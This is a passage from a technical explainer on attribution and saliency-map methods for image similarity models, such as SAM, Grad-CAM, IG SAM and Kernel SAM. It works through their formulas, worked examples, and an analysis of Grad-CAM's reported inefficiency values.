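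FIxLIP, a method by Baniecki and colleagues, weights the images differently. It keeps each part with probability p, so a p above 0.5 gives more weight to images that are mostly intact. Like Hamilton and colleagues' method, it fits a quadratic model to the scores, but its coefficients are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which are related to the Shapley–Taylor indices. These satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but not efficiency in general. For the bird with p = 0.8, the credits are 0.46 for the head and 0.26 for the wings, which again sum to 0.72. The Shapley values sum correctly only because they give the almost empty images their full weight, so a user who doubts the model's scores on those images has a reason to give up efficiency.

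Changing the background helps with some of these problems but creates others. A blurred copy looks more natural than a black square, but it preserves most of the colour. If a necklace and a ring match because both are gold, blurring the necklace may hardly change the score, and the map will assign the necklace little importance. Painting it grey would remove the colour and could make the necklace appear important. Small differences in how a paper describes the filler therefore matter too. Hamilton and colleagues describe the filler for SBSM as an average colour in one part of their appendix and as black in another.

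Superpixels also limit the detail of a map. Cutting a 224 by 224 image into 50 superpixels gives about 1,000 pixels each, roughly the area that one cell covers in ResNet50's 7 by 7 feature map. Superpixels follow colour boundaries, so the map looks sharper than an enlarged 7 by 7 grid, but it has only 50 values to the grid's 49. If the model relies on a logo that takes up a tenth of a superpixel, the map highlights the whole superpixel.

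LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE draw their masks at random, so two runs on the same pair can produce different maps. Using more masks reduces the difference. SBSM with a regular sliding window has no random step, and XAITK's *Similarity Based Saliency Maps*, a documentation page for an explanation toolkit, notes that the map for a pair stays the same unless the model changes. A repeatable map can still be wrong, for example because the window is too small to hide a whole object.

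*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) tested xFace, a query-only method, on a face recognition model used to decide whether two photographs show the same person. On one standard dataset, xFace averaged 0.787 for insertion and 0.282 for deletion, while random maps scored 0.658 on both. But its results varied widely between pairs, and on some it did no better than a random map. Ozturk and colleagues see this as a weakness of methods that alter the input. However, xSSAB, which uses backpropagation, had worse averages on the same dataset, at 0.660 and 0.481, so using the network's internals didn't solve the problem.

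One proposed network encodes small patches of each face separately and averages the results, so its similarity score splits into contributions from pairs of patches. This avoids the unnatural inputs that masking creates, but it requires training a new model, so it can't explain one already in use.

*Found in Translation* (2025) also only queries the model, but it uses meaningful facial features to guide its alterations and adds written descriptions of the results. These features are easier to discuss than superpixels, but a model may rely on textures that people don't notice, and a list of features chosen in advance could miss them.

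## How do methods that read feature maps and gradients work?

In the 2022 comparison, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP each scored 5,000 altered images to explain one pair of images. Methods that use the network's internals need far fewer passes through the backbone. They run it once on each image, and once more on the background if there is one, then compute the credits from the feature maps and the head. When the head is average pooling followed by an inner product, an exact formula gives the Shapley values. The other methods differ mainly in how they handle heads that the formula doesn't fit.

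### The exact case: SAM

Suppose the score is the plain inner product of the two pooled vectors, without the division by their lengths. The parts are the positions on y's feature map, and removing a position means replacing its channel values with those of a background map b. Hamilton and colleagues derive each position's Shapley value from three of the four axioms:

1. *Linearity.* GAP is an average, so the score is a sum with one term for each position. A position's credit is the sum of its credits in all these terms.
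2. *Dummy.* Each term changes only when its own position changes, so every other position gets zero credit in it.
3. *Efficiency.* The one position left gets the whole change in its term when the image replaces the background.

The result is

$$\phi_{hw}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_c \mathrm{GAP}(x)_c\,(y_{chw}-b_{chw})$$

A position adds the same amount whichever others are already present, so all orders agree and there is nothing to sample. Hamilton and colleagues call this the Search Activation Map, or SAM, because it has the form of CAM with GAP(x) in place of the class weights. (It is unrelated to the Segment Anything Model.)

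Suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels, one responding to wheels and the other to grass. One position shows a wheel, with values (4, 0), two show grass, with (0, 2) each, and one shows sky, with (0, 0). Averaging the positions gives a pooled vector of (1, 1), and the other image's pooled vector is (2, 1). The background is a blurred copy of the first image that still looks greenish, with (0, 1) at every position. The inner product with the other image's vector is 3 for the full image and 1 for the background. SAM gives the wheel 1.75, each patch of grass 0.25 and the sky −0.25. These credits sum to 2, the difference between the two inner products, as efficiency requires. The sky's credit is negative because blurring it would add a little grass, which the other image also has.

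### Extending the formula to other heads

Zhu, Yang and Chen had already published a similar formula, without the background, in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (2019). They apply it to cosine similarity by dividing each contribution by the lengths of the two full vectors. In the example, the wheel contributes 0.63, each patch of grass 0.16 and the sky 0, for a total of 0.95, which is the cosine.

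The sum is exact, but the individual credits don't predict how the score changes when a region is removed. If we set one patch of grass to zero, the pooled vector becomes (1, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (2, 1). The cosine rises to 1, since the picture had too much grass relative to the other image. The formula doesn't capture this because it keeps the vector's length fixed, and removing a region changes that length. Hamilton and colleagues therefore note that SAM violates the Shapley axioms when the score is a cosine.

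Zhu and colleagues also cover heads with more layers. At inference, fully connected layers and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, are linear apart from a bias. They merge such layers into one set of weights for each position. The bias produces extra terms, which they either drop or partly include, giving two versions of the map. For max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each channel, they multiply the feature map by a mask that is 1 at the highest position and 0 elsewhere. They treat ReLU similarly. They replace any other differentiable layer with its first-order Taylor approximation, the linear function that matches its value and slope at the current input.

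Hamilton and colleagues point out that this amounts to computing Shapley values for a linear approximation of the head. These can differ a lot from the Shapley values of the head itself. Suppose a channel has a value of 5 at one position, 4.9 at another and zero elsewhere. Under max pooling, the mask assigns all the credit to the first position, but removing that position would lower the pooled value by only 0.1, because the maximum would then be 4.9. With a background of zero, the head's Shapley values for the two positions are 2.55 and 2.45.

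### Which positions match which

Since both images pass through an average, multiplying out the inner product gives one term for every pair of positions. With a as the background for x, the entries of the second-order table are

$$\phi_{hw,ij}=\frac{1}{H^2W^2}\sum_c (x_{chw}-a_{chw})(y_{cij}-b_{cij})$$

Hamilton and colleagues prove that these are the Shapley–Taylor indices for this head. With zero backgrounds, each entry is the correlation between the channel values at two positions, which Zhu and colleagues also compute. If only a is zero, the entries for each position of y add up to that position's first-order SAM value.

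Zhu and colleagues tested the table on a model that matches street panoramas with aerial photographs of the same place. They rotated the aerial photograph and used the explanations to estimate the angle. With first-order heatmaps, they compared the brightest point in each, though the two points can fall on different objects. With the table, they took the brightest point in the panorama and looked up its best match in the aerial view. In one example, the true angle was 30°, the heatmaps gave 211.9° and the table gave 31.9°. The table came within 3.5° for more than 16% of 8,884 pairs, compared with less than 12% for the heatmaps. With both methods, many of the failures were off by about 180° because a road looks much the same from either end.

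The table can also explain a wrong match. When Zhu and colleagues searched for people with shoes like those in a query photograph, one of the top results showed no shoes. The table linked the shoes to a purse, and the researchers suggest that the model matched the two because both were red.

For heads that aren't linear, one option is integrated Jacobians, which apply the idea of integrated gradients to both inputs. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For encoders g and h, whose output vectors have entries k, the attribution for input features i and j is

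$$A_{ij}=\sum_k\left[(x_i-a_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]\left[(y_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}\,d\beta\right]$$

Each integral runs along the straight line from the background to the input. If both encoders consist only of GAP, the derivatives are constant and the formula reduces to the SAM table. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* uses a black image as the visual background. The derivation requires differentiable encoders that process their inputs independently, so it excludes models that mix the two images before the final comparison. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, the version whose entries sum exactly to the score requires fine-tuning the model, while an approximate version works on existing models and correlates well enough with the exact one.

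Ordinary integrated gradients apply to models with two encoders when one input stays fixed. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) treats them as inapplicable to such models and therefore uses integrated Jacobians.

### Grad-CAM for a similarity score

For a similarity score, the steps of Grad-CAM are:

1. Run both images through the network and compute the score d(x, y).
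2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every value in y's feature map.
3. Average the gradient over all positions, which gives one weight α_c for each channel.
4. At each position, multiply the channel values by these weights and add them up.
5. Optionally apply ReLU, which removes negative values.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\frac{\partial d}{\partial y_{chw}}, \qquad M_{hw}=\sum_c \alpha_c\, y_{chw}$$

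Swapping the roles of x and y gives a heatmap for the other image.

If the head is GAP and an inner product, the gradient is GAP(x)_c/HW at every position. Averaging then loses nothing, and before the ReLU the map equals SAM with a background of zero. With cosine similarity, the gradient with respect to the pooled vector Y = GAP(y), with X = GAP(x), is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial Y}=\frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}-d\,\frac{Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

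*GAM* (Barkan, Armstrong et al., 2021) uses this formula to explain why Grad-CAM does badly with cosine similarity. In networks such as ResNet and DenseNet, a ReLU comes before the pooling, so X and Y have no negative entries. The inner product therefore gives no negative gradients, but the cosine can, because the second term is subtracted. An important region may respond in several channels with negative weights, and if these outweigh the positive ones, the ReLU in step 5 sets the region to zero.

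The positive and negative values cancel completely when the cosine is computed directly from the GAP output. Multiplying the whole feature map by a constant leaves the cosine unchanged, so the values in the Grad-CAM map must sum to zero before the ReLU. In the example, the wheel gets 0.16, each patch of grass gets −0.08 and the sky gets zero. Grad-CAM correctly indicates that a little more grass would lower the score. But the map describes how the score responds to small changes around the current picture, so it doesn't divide up the score of 0.95.

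Two studies found that Grad-CAM's maps improve when the gradient is taken from the inner product, before it is divided by length to give the cosine. Zhu and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions in photographs of birds and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half. Grad-CAM succeeded on 16.7% of images with the cosine and 48.3% with the inner product. Their own method reached 50.6% without the bias terms and 44.9% with them. For each method, they used the threshold that scored best on these same images. Barkan and colleagues measured the average overlap on 3,000 ImageNet pairs. Switching from cosine to inner product raised Grad-CAM's result from 39.1% to 57.3% on a ResNet and from 52.8% to 58.9% on a DenseNet.

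These tests measure whether the map finds the object, but the model does not always rely on the object. Zhu and colleagues used box accuracy to compare two models, and interpreted the lower score of one (55.6% against 59.0%) as a sign that it relied more on the background. A low score can therefore mean that the map is bad, or that the map is accurate but the model relies on something other than the object. The inner-product version also explains a different quantity from the cosine similarity used to rank the search results.

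The averaging in step 3 also causes problems with other heads. Face recognition networks often flatten the feature map into one long vector and pass it to a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. Suppose a channel raises the score when active on the left of the image and lowers it by the same amount when active on the right. The gradients average to zero, so the channel disappears from the map although it matters on both sides. With max pooling, the gradient is zero except at the position of each channel's highest value, but averaging spreads it over all positions. Zhu and colleagues show that skipping the average and multiplying each value by its own gradient gives the same result as their decomposition for both kinds of classifier head.

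GAM, the method of Barkan and colleagues, also keeps each gradient at its position in the feature map. It sets negative gradients and negative activations to zero before multiplying them, so it can't show evidence against a match. It then averages the maps from the last few layers. With the last two layers and cosine similarity, it reached an overlap of 58.6% on the ResNet and 60.7% on the DenseNet.

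Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights positions unequally, has the opposite weakness to Grad-CAM. It passes the score through an exponential function, which can make the values explode when the score is an unbounded inner product. Barkan and colleagues multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the average percentage drop in similarity, where lower is better. On ResNet101, using one layer, the results were:

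| Method | Cosine | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.21 | 2.16 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 53.45 |
| GAM | 0.75 | 2.15 |

A uniformly bright heatmap would leave the image intact and get the best possible score, zero, so small differences in this test mean little. But the increase from 0.75 to 53.45 shows that changing only the similarity function can make a method fail on the same backbone.

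### Weights from the image vectors: VESM and SFAM

VESM runs Grad-CAM on a weighted sum of the image vector's entries instead of on the similarity score. Zheng and colleagues first scale the two vectors, f^x and f^y, to length 1. For a matching pair, the sum is

$$s=\sum_k \bigl(1-|f^x_k-f^y_k|\bigr)\, f^y_k$$

For a non-matching pair, the weights are |f^x − f^y|. A model trained on triplets compares an anchor image with a matching image and a non-matching one. For such a model, the method computes the weights for both pairs and multiplies them, so a dimension gets a large weight only if it brings the matching pair together and separates the non-matching pair.

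In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the anchor has 0.80 in one dimension and its match has 0.78, which gives a weight of 0.98. In another dimension, the anchor has 0.99. A vector of length 1 cannot contain both 0.80 and 0.99, and real entries are usually much smaller. In a vector of length 1 with 2,048 entries, like ResNet50's, the root-mean-square entry is about 0.02. Two entries of that size differ very little, so nearly all the weights for a matching pair are close to 1, and replacing the other image may hardly change the heatmap.

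Hamilton and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they blurred the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest in the Pascal VOC photographs, the similarity fell least for VESM on all four backbones, by 0.04 to 0.13. On bird photographs with DenseNet121, however, VESM's drop of 0.15 was larger than the 0.10 for Grad-CAM and 0.12 for SAM. Zheng and colleagues report that VESM gives better heatmaps than Grad-CAM, but they applied Grad-CAM to an added classification output, not to the similarity score itself.

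Liao and colleagues also base the weights on differences between the vectors, but their Similar Feature Activation Map (SFAM) doesn't use gradients. For N channels, the weight of channel n is

$$\omega_n=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(1-\frac{(X_n-Y_n)^2}{\sum_m (X_m-Y_m)^2}\right)$$

They rescale the weights so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, take the weighted sum of the feature map's channels, and enlarge the result. This version is for models that compare images by Euclidean distance. For cosine similarity, they first divide each vector by its length.

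They argue that the cosine version measures each channel's contribution to the score, because ω_n increases with the product of the two normalised entries. But that relationship holds only if the squares of the entries stay fixed, and they vary from channel to channel. A channel with 0.01 in both vectors gets the maximum weight although it adds only 0.0001 to the cosine, while a channel with 0.30 and 0.25 adds 0.075 and gets a lower weight. The weights therefore measure how closely the two entries agree, not how much the channel contributes, although multiplying by the feature map reduces the effect of weak channels.

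With a ResNet50 and cosine similarity, 69.1% of SFAM's boxes for locating birds were correct, against 58.8% for Zhu and colleagues' method. With a ResNet12 and Euclidean distance, SFAM reached 69.7%, and the best alternative 62.3%. Liao and colleagues tested only these two networks. SFAM requires entry n of the vector to come from channel n of the feature map, although they describe it as working "without any constraints to the CNN architecture". If a fully connected layer after the pooling mixes the channels, the weights no longer correspond to individual channels.

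### IG SAM and Kernel SAM: keeping the real head

Hamilton and colleagues propose two methods that use the head as it is. IG SAM applies integrated gradients to the feature map:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{hw}=\sum_c (y_{chw}-b_{chw})\int_0^1\frac{\partial d\bigl(x,\,b+\alpha(y-b)\bigr)}{\partial y_{chw}}\,d\alpha$$

Grad-CAM computes the gradient once, at the finished feature map, and averages it over positions. IG SAM computes it at many points between the background and the feature map and keeps each position's gradient separate. IG SAM therefore doesn't need a linear head or equal gradients at all positions, but the head must still be differentiable. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100 evaluations.

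A background of zero, which Hamilton and colleagues describe as common in Grad-CAM, doesn't work for IG SAM when GAP feeds directly into cosine similarity. Near zero, a tiny change can turn the pooled vector in any direction, so the gradients grow without bound and the integral generally doesn't converge. Hamilton and colleagues instead use the feature map of a blurred image in their experiments.

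Kernel SAM removes the need for gradients as well. It replaces random sets of positions in the feature maps with background, scores the altered maps with the head, and fits Kernel SHAP's weighted regression to those scores. Each sample requires running only the head, which takes far less compute than running the backbone.

For the wheel and the grass, with the blurred background, the cosine is 0.45 for the background and 0.95 for the full picture. The credits should therefore sum to 0.50:

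| Method | Wheel | Each patch of grass | Sky | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, divided by the vectors' lengths | 0.55 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM, before ReLU | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG SAM | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SAM, using all subsets | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

IG SAM and Kernel SAM assign negative credit to the grass, because the picture has too much of it, and positive credit to the sky, because it doesn't add more. SAM reverses both signs. The two corrected methods differ because IG SAM estimates Aumann–Shapley values and Kernel SAM estimates Shapley values.

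In the blurring test on Pascal VOC, IG SAM and Kernel SAM improved on SAM by the same amount. The drop in similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.20 on DenseNet121, from 0.21 to 0.25 on MoCo v2, from 0.07 to 0.11 on ResNet50 and from 0.11 to 0.14 on VGG11. On MS COCO, IG SAM was better than SAM only on DenseNet121 and tied on the other three backbones, while Kernel SAM was better on all four, by 0.02 to 0.06. IG SAM's advantage therefore seems to depend on the photographs as well as the head.

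### What fails on another network

The table shows what happens to each method when one part of the usual design changes.

| Method | Max pooling instead of GAP | Fully connected layer after GAP | Cosine instead of inner product | No gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Formula no longer applies | Formula no longer applies | Ignores changes in length | Works |
| Zhu and colleagues | Credits only the highest position | Works, with extra terms for the bias | Ignores changes in length | Works if the layers are linear or have a known mask |
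| Grad-CAM | Also credits positions that max pooling ignores | Works | Positive and negative values cancel | Fails |
| VESM | Also credits positions that max pooling ignores | Works | Unchanged, since it doesn't use the score | Fails |
| SFAM | Also credits positions that max pooling ignores | Weights no longer match channels | Has a separate version | Works |
| IG SAM | Works | Works | Works with a suitable background | Fails |
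| Kernel SAM | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Kernel SAM works with every change to the head, but like the others it needs a spatial grid. Even with a grid, replacing the values at one position leaves traces of the same object at neighbouring positions, because their values come from overlapping areas of the image. This may be one reason why Kernel SHAP, which hides the pixels themselves, did better than Kernel SAM in the blurring test on Pascal VOC, with drops of 0.24 against 0.20 on DenseNet121 and 0.30 against 0.25 on MoCo v2. The test itself also alters pixels, which favours methods that do the same.

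## Why does Grad-CAM show such large inefficiency on some backbones?

Inefficiency measures how far an explanation's coefficients are from adding up to the score difference that they should explain. If φ_i is the coefficient of part i, then

$$\text{inefficiency}=\Bigl|\sum_i \phi_i-\bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Hamilton and colleagues report these averages for first-order explanations on the Pascal VOC photographs:

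| Method | Inefficiency |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.9 on ResNet50, 12.8 on DenseNet121, 4.20 on VGG11, 0.46 on MoCo v2 |
| SAM | 0.47 to 0.56, depending on the backbone |
| LIME | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| IG SAM | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP, Kernel SAM | 0.00 |

(Some machine-read copies of the paper's tables have "CCAM" where the original has GCAM, the label for Grad-CAM.)

The methods in the last row satisfy efficiency by construction. IG SAM would also satisfy it if it computed its integral exactly, and its small remainder is expected with a limited number of steps.

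Grad-CAM's larger inefficiency values are strange given how small the score is. In a network whose feature map comes after a ReLU, the pooled vectors have no negative entries, so the cosine of any two is between 0 and 1, and the difference v(N) − v(∅) can't exceed 1. For an inefficiency of 14.9, the coefficients must add up to about 14 or more in absolute value, although they are supposed to divide up a quantity no larger than 1.

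Hamilton and colleagues found this pattern on three datasets besides Pascal VOC, including MS COCO and the CUB bird photographs.

### Why the architecture alone can't be the cause

The CUB results include two versions of ResNet50: the usual ImageNet classifier and one trained with metric learning, which teaches a network to place similar images close together. Grad-CAM's inefficiency is 15.5 on the classifier and 5.23 on the metric-learning version. Both have the same architecture and produce the same grid, so the threefold difference must come from their weights or from how the experiment handled each network.

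MoCo v2 has a value of 0.44 on the same dataset. Hamilton and colleagues identify this model only as the 800-epoch version, and the 800-epoch MoCo v2 that its developers released is a ResNet50. If they used that model, the values for ResNet50 differ by a factor of 35.

Architecture could still contribute. VGG11 and ResNet50 were both trained on ImageNet labels, yet Grad-CAM's inefficiency on Pascal VOC is 4.20 for VGG11 and 14.9 for ResNet50. Their weights also differ, so this comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of the weights.

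Reading the feature map is also not enough to produce a large error. SAM, IG SAM and Kernel SAM read the feature maps of these backbones too, and none of them exceeds 0.56 on Pascal VOC. The cause must be something Grad-CAM does with the map that the other three methods don't.

### Grad-CAM as integrated gradients with one sample

Hamilton and colleagues compare Grad-CAM with integrated gradients in their Proposition 4.2. Let f be a differentiable function of the feature map y, and let the background be zero. If integrated gradients use only one sample, at the far end of the line from the background to y (α = 1), the credit for position (h, w) is

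$$\sum_c y_{chw}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_{chw}}$$

Grad-CAM's value for the same position is

$$\sum_c y_{chw}\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_{cij}}\right)$$

Grad-CAM differs only in replacing the gradient at (h, w) with the channel's average gradient. The two expressions agree if the gradient is the same at every position within each channel. According to the proposition, Grad-CAM is equivalent to one-sample integrated gradients only under this condition. (They can coincide by chance for a particular image, for instance if the gradients differ only in channels that are zero everywhere.) Hamilton and colleagues add that the typical f doesn't meet the condition, and that Grad-CAM then also violates the dummy axiom.

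Image segmentation is a case where the condition fails. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a user may want to know why it labelled one region as it did. Seg-Grad-CAM extends Grad-CAM to explain such regions, but *Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Meriaudeau, 2023) points out that Seg-Grad-CAM's design prevents it from using spatial information in these explanations. The paper's replacement is inspired by HiResCAM, which multiplies each value in the feature map by its own gradient. The paper compares Seg-Grad-CAM and the replacement visually with RISE.

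In a similarity model with GAP, however, raising y_chw by a small amount ε raises the pooled value of channel c by ε/HW, wherever (h, w) is on the grid. Any score computed from the pooled vector, including the cosine, therefore has the same gradient at every position. If Hamilton and colleagues took the feature map immediately before GAP, the backbones they tested meet the condition in their proposition, and averaging the gradients loses no information.

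The remaining error comes from using one gradient sample instead of an integral. This adds no error when f is linear, because the gradient is then constant along the line. A classifier with GAP computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pooled channels plus a constant, so its Grad-CAM map adds up exactly to the class score minus that constant. Cosine similarity is nonlinear, so the gradient at the end of the line can be very different from the gradient along the rest of it. This is why, according to Hamilton and colleagues, Grad-CAM agrees with the Shapley values for GAP classifiers but not for their similarity scores.

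### Why the map sums to zero

With GAP and cosine similarity, this error has a simple form. Because the cosine ignores length, the Grad-CAM map sums to zero before its ReLU. The gradient with respect to the pooled vector Y = GAP(y), with X = GAP(x), confirms it:

$$\sum_{h,w}M_{hw}=Y\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial Y}=Y\cdot\left(\frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert\lVert Y\rVert}-d\,\frac{Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}\right)=d-d=0$$

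The inefficiency of an unrectified map (one without the ReLU) is therefore |v(N) − v(∅)|. It doesn't depend on what the map looks like, and for non-negative features it can't exceed 1.

The value of 0.46 for MoCo v2 is consistent with this, and would mean that replacing the whole image with its background changes the similarity by that much on average. This is plausible, because blurring just the 30% of pixels that Kernel SHAP ranked highest lowered MoCo v2's similarity by 0.30 on the same photographs. This formula can't produce the values for the other three backbones.

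Grad-CAM would be inefficient for most backgrounds even without the exact cancellation, because its formula doesn't contain the background. Replacing a blurred copy of the image with a grey background changes v(∅), and therefore the total that the coefficients should sum to, but not the map. Hamilton and colleagues say that a variant of Grad-CAM by Fu and colleagues (2020), which adds a penalty for inefficiency, is more efficient than the original but not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms.

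### Why a background of zero doesn't work

Proposition 4.2 uses a background of zero, which is a natural choice for a classifier. For the cosine, this leaves v(∅) undefined because the formula divides by the length of the background's vector. Taking a limit doesn't define it either, because the result depends on the direction from which the vector approaches zero. If x is (1, 0), a very short vector along (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with x, while one along (0, 1) has a cosine of 0. Software often adds a small constant to the denominator and returns 0, but this value is a convention, not a property of the model.

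Taking more samples doesn't help, because the integral doesn't converge. Every point on the line from zero to y has the same direction as y, so each sample gives coefficients that sum to zero, while the gradient at a fraction α of the way along is 1/α times as large as at the end. With 100 evenly spaced samples, integrated gradients therefore return the Grad-CAM map multiplied by

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{100}\approx 5.19$$

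With 1,000 samples the multiplier is 7.49, and it has no upper limit. The heatmap alone would look the same each time, because rescaling the colours hides the multiplier. The background has to point in a different direction from y, as the feature map of a blurred image generally does.

### A worked example

Suppose the feature map has two positions and two channels. The other image's pooled vector is (1, 0). The positions have values y₁ = (2, 0) and y₂ = (0, 2), and the background has (0, 1) at both.

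The pooled vector of the full map is (1, 1), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 0.707. The pooled background is (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The coefficients should therefore sum to 0.707.

The Shapley values require the scores of the two partial maps. Keeping only the first position gives a pooled vector of (1, 0.5) and a score of 0.894, and keeping only the second gives (0, 1.5) and a score of 0. The first position adds 0.894 when added first and 0.707 when added second, which averages to 0.801. The second position adds 0 when added first and −0.187 when added second, which averages to −0.094. Its credit is negative because it pulls the pooled vector away from the direction of (1, 0).

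For Grad-CAM, the gradient of the cosine with respect to the pooled vector is (0.354, −0.354). Dividing by the number of positions gives channel weights of 0.177 and −0.177. Multiplying these by the values at each position gives 0.354 and −0.354.

| Method | First position | Second position | Sum | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.801 | −0.094 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, full integral | 0.854 | −0.146 | 0.707 | 0 |
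| Integrated gradients, one sample at α = 1 | 0.530 | −0.177 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Grad-CAM, before ReLU | 0.354 | −0.354 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Grad-CAM, after ReLU | 0.354 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| SAM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.293 |

Both versions of integrated gradients in the table use the (0, 1) background, so comparing them with Grad-CAM separates the error from lacking a proper background from the error from using only one sample. With a proper background, the one-sample method's sum rises from 0 to 0.354, half of what it should be. The other half is missing because the cosine rises steeply near the background and flattens out towards y, and the method samples only the flatter end. Using two samples, at a quarter and three quarters of the way from the background to y, brings the sum to 0.713.

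SAM's error has another source. Its formula gives 1 and 0 because it explains the inner product, which rises from 0 to 1, and not the cosine. Dividing by the lengths of the two full vectors changes these credits to 0.707 and 0, which have the right sum. That happens only because this background has no similarity to the other image. With B = GAP(b), the inefficiency of the divided version is in general

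$$v(\emptyset)\,\left|1-\frac{\lVert B\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert}\right|$$

If the norm of the background's vector is no larger than that of the image's, this is at most v(∅), and so at most 1 for non-negative features. If Hamilton and colleagues divided SAM's coefficients this way, that would explain why SAM's inefficiency is similar on all four backbones while Grad-CAM's varies.

### How much ReLU can add

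ReLU removes the negative values from a Grad-CAM map, so the map no longer sums to zero. In the example, this happens to lower the inefficiency from 0.707 to 0.354, but it also removes the correct information that the second position counts against the match.

It can't produce a value near 15. Let y_hw be the vector of channel values at one position. Before ReLU, the map's value there is

$$M_{hw}=\frac{1}{HW}\left(\frac{X\cdot y_{hw}}{\lVert X\rVert\lVert Y\rVert}-d\,\frac{Y\cdot y_{hw}}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}\right)$$

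If the features have no negative entries, neither fraction can be negative. Subtracting the second can only make the result smaller, so the value after ReLU is never more than the part that comes from the first fraction. Adding these parts over all positions gives

$$\sum_{h,w}\max(M_{hw},0)\le\frac{X\cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert\lVert Y\rVert}=d\le 1$$

The rectified sum therefore lies between zero and the similarity score. It should equal v(N) − v(∅), which is at most 1 in absolute value. Together, these limits mean that the inefficiency still can't exceed 1.

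The argument requires both images to have non-negative features, which they do if the same network produces both maps and ends with a ReLU. A different argument requires only y's features to be non-negative and shows that the rectified sum is at most 0.5. Pooling y's features separately over the positions that ReLU keeps and those it sets to zero gives two non-negative vectors that add up to Y. The part of either vector perpendicular to Y is therefore at most half as long as Y. The gradient is perpendicular to Y and no longer than 1/‖Y‖, so the rectified sum is at most (‖Y‖/2) × (1/‖Y‖) = 0.5. If the other image's features could be negative, the score could be too, and v(N) − v(∅) could be as large as 2, but the inefficiency would still be at most 2.5.

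So Grad-CAM, as usually defined and applied just before GAP, can't have an average inefficiency of 4.20, 12.8 or 14.9 when the score is a cosine of non-negative features. Either some further factor multiplied the coefficients, or the map came from somewhere else in the network. The paper doesn't state this conclusion, which follows from the formulas. Hamilton and colleagues don't explain why the values differ so much between backbones or say how they scaled or summed Grad-CAM's coefficients.

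The problem affected Grad-CAM but not IG SAM, which also multiplies feature-map values by gradients of the score. IG SAM's coefficients sum to within 0.05 of the right total, so the gradients were probably correct. The problem is more likely in how the experiment turned them into Grad-CAM coefficients.

### Summing where the formula averages

One possible cause is that Grad-CAM computes its channel weights by averaging gradients over positions instead of summing them. On a 7 by 7 grid, the sum is 49 times the average, so this choice greatly affects inefficiency. It doesn't affect the displayed heatmap, because rescaling the map for display removes the constant factor.

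Enlarging the heatmap is another possible cause. If the experiment enlarged a 7 by 7 map to the size of the image and then summed its pixels, each cell would count about 1,024 times, once for each pixel in its 32 by 32 patch. At 1,024 pixels per position, the rectified sum in the worked example would rise from 0.354 to 362.

Neither factor, 49 or 1,024, changes the sum of an unrectified map, because that sum is zero. (Some interpolation settings give edge cells less weight than central ones, so positive and negative values would no longer cancel.) Both explanations therefore normally need the ReLU as well. The table shows how large the rectified sums would have to be, before multiplication, to give the reported inefficiencies, assuming that the average of v(N) − v(∅) is between 0 and 1.

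| Backbone | Reported inefficiency | Rectified sum needed with a factor of 49 | Rectified sum needed with a factor of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 14.9 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.015 to 0.016 |
| DenseNet121 | 12.8 | 0.26 to 0.28 | about 0.013 |
| VGG11 | 4.20 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.46 | at most 0.03 | at most 0.0014 |

All of these are below the limit of 0.5, so either factor is arithmetically possible. But the factor would be the same for every network with this grid, so the rectified sums on ResNet50 would have to be at least ten times those on MoCo v2. That would require MoCo v2's Grad-CAM maps to be zero at nearly every position. This can't be ruled out, but MoCo v2's score does react to changes in the image. In the blurring test on Pascal VOC, its similarity fell by 0.21 for the regions that SAM ranked highest, compared with 0.07 for ResNet50.

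### A vector length that doesn't cancel

A factor that differs between networks, such as the norm of the pooled vector, would fit the pattern better. The norm cancels in a correct calculation, because doubling every value in the feature map halves the gradient of the cosine and leaves the products that make up the Grad-CAM map unchanged.

The cancellation fails if the gradient and the feature map come from different sides of the normalisation. Suppose the code scales the pooled vectors to length 1, takes the gradient of the score with respect to the scaled vector, and then multiplies it by the original feature map. The coefficients then sum to

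$$\frac{X\cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert}=\lVert Y\rVert\,d$$

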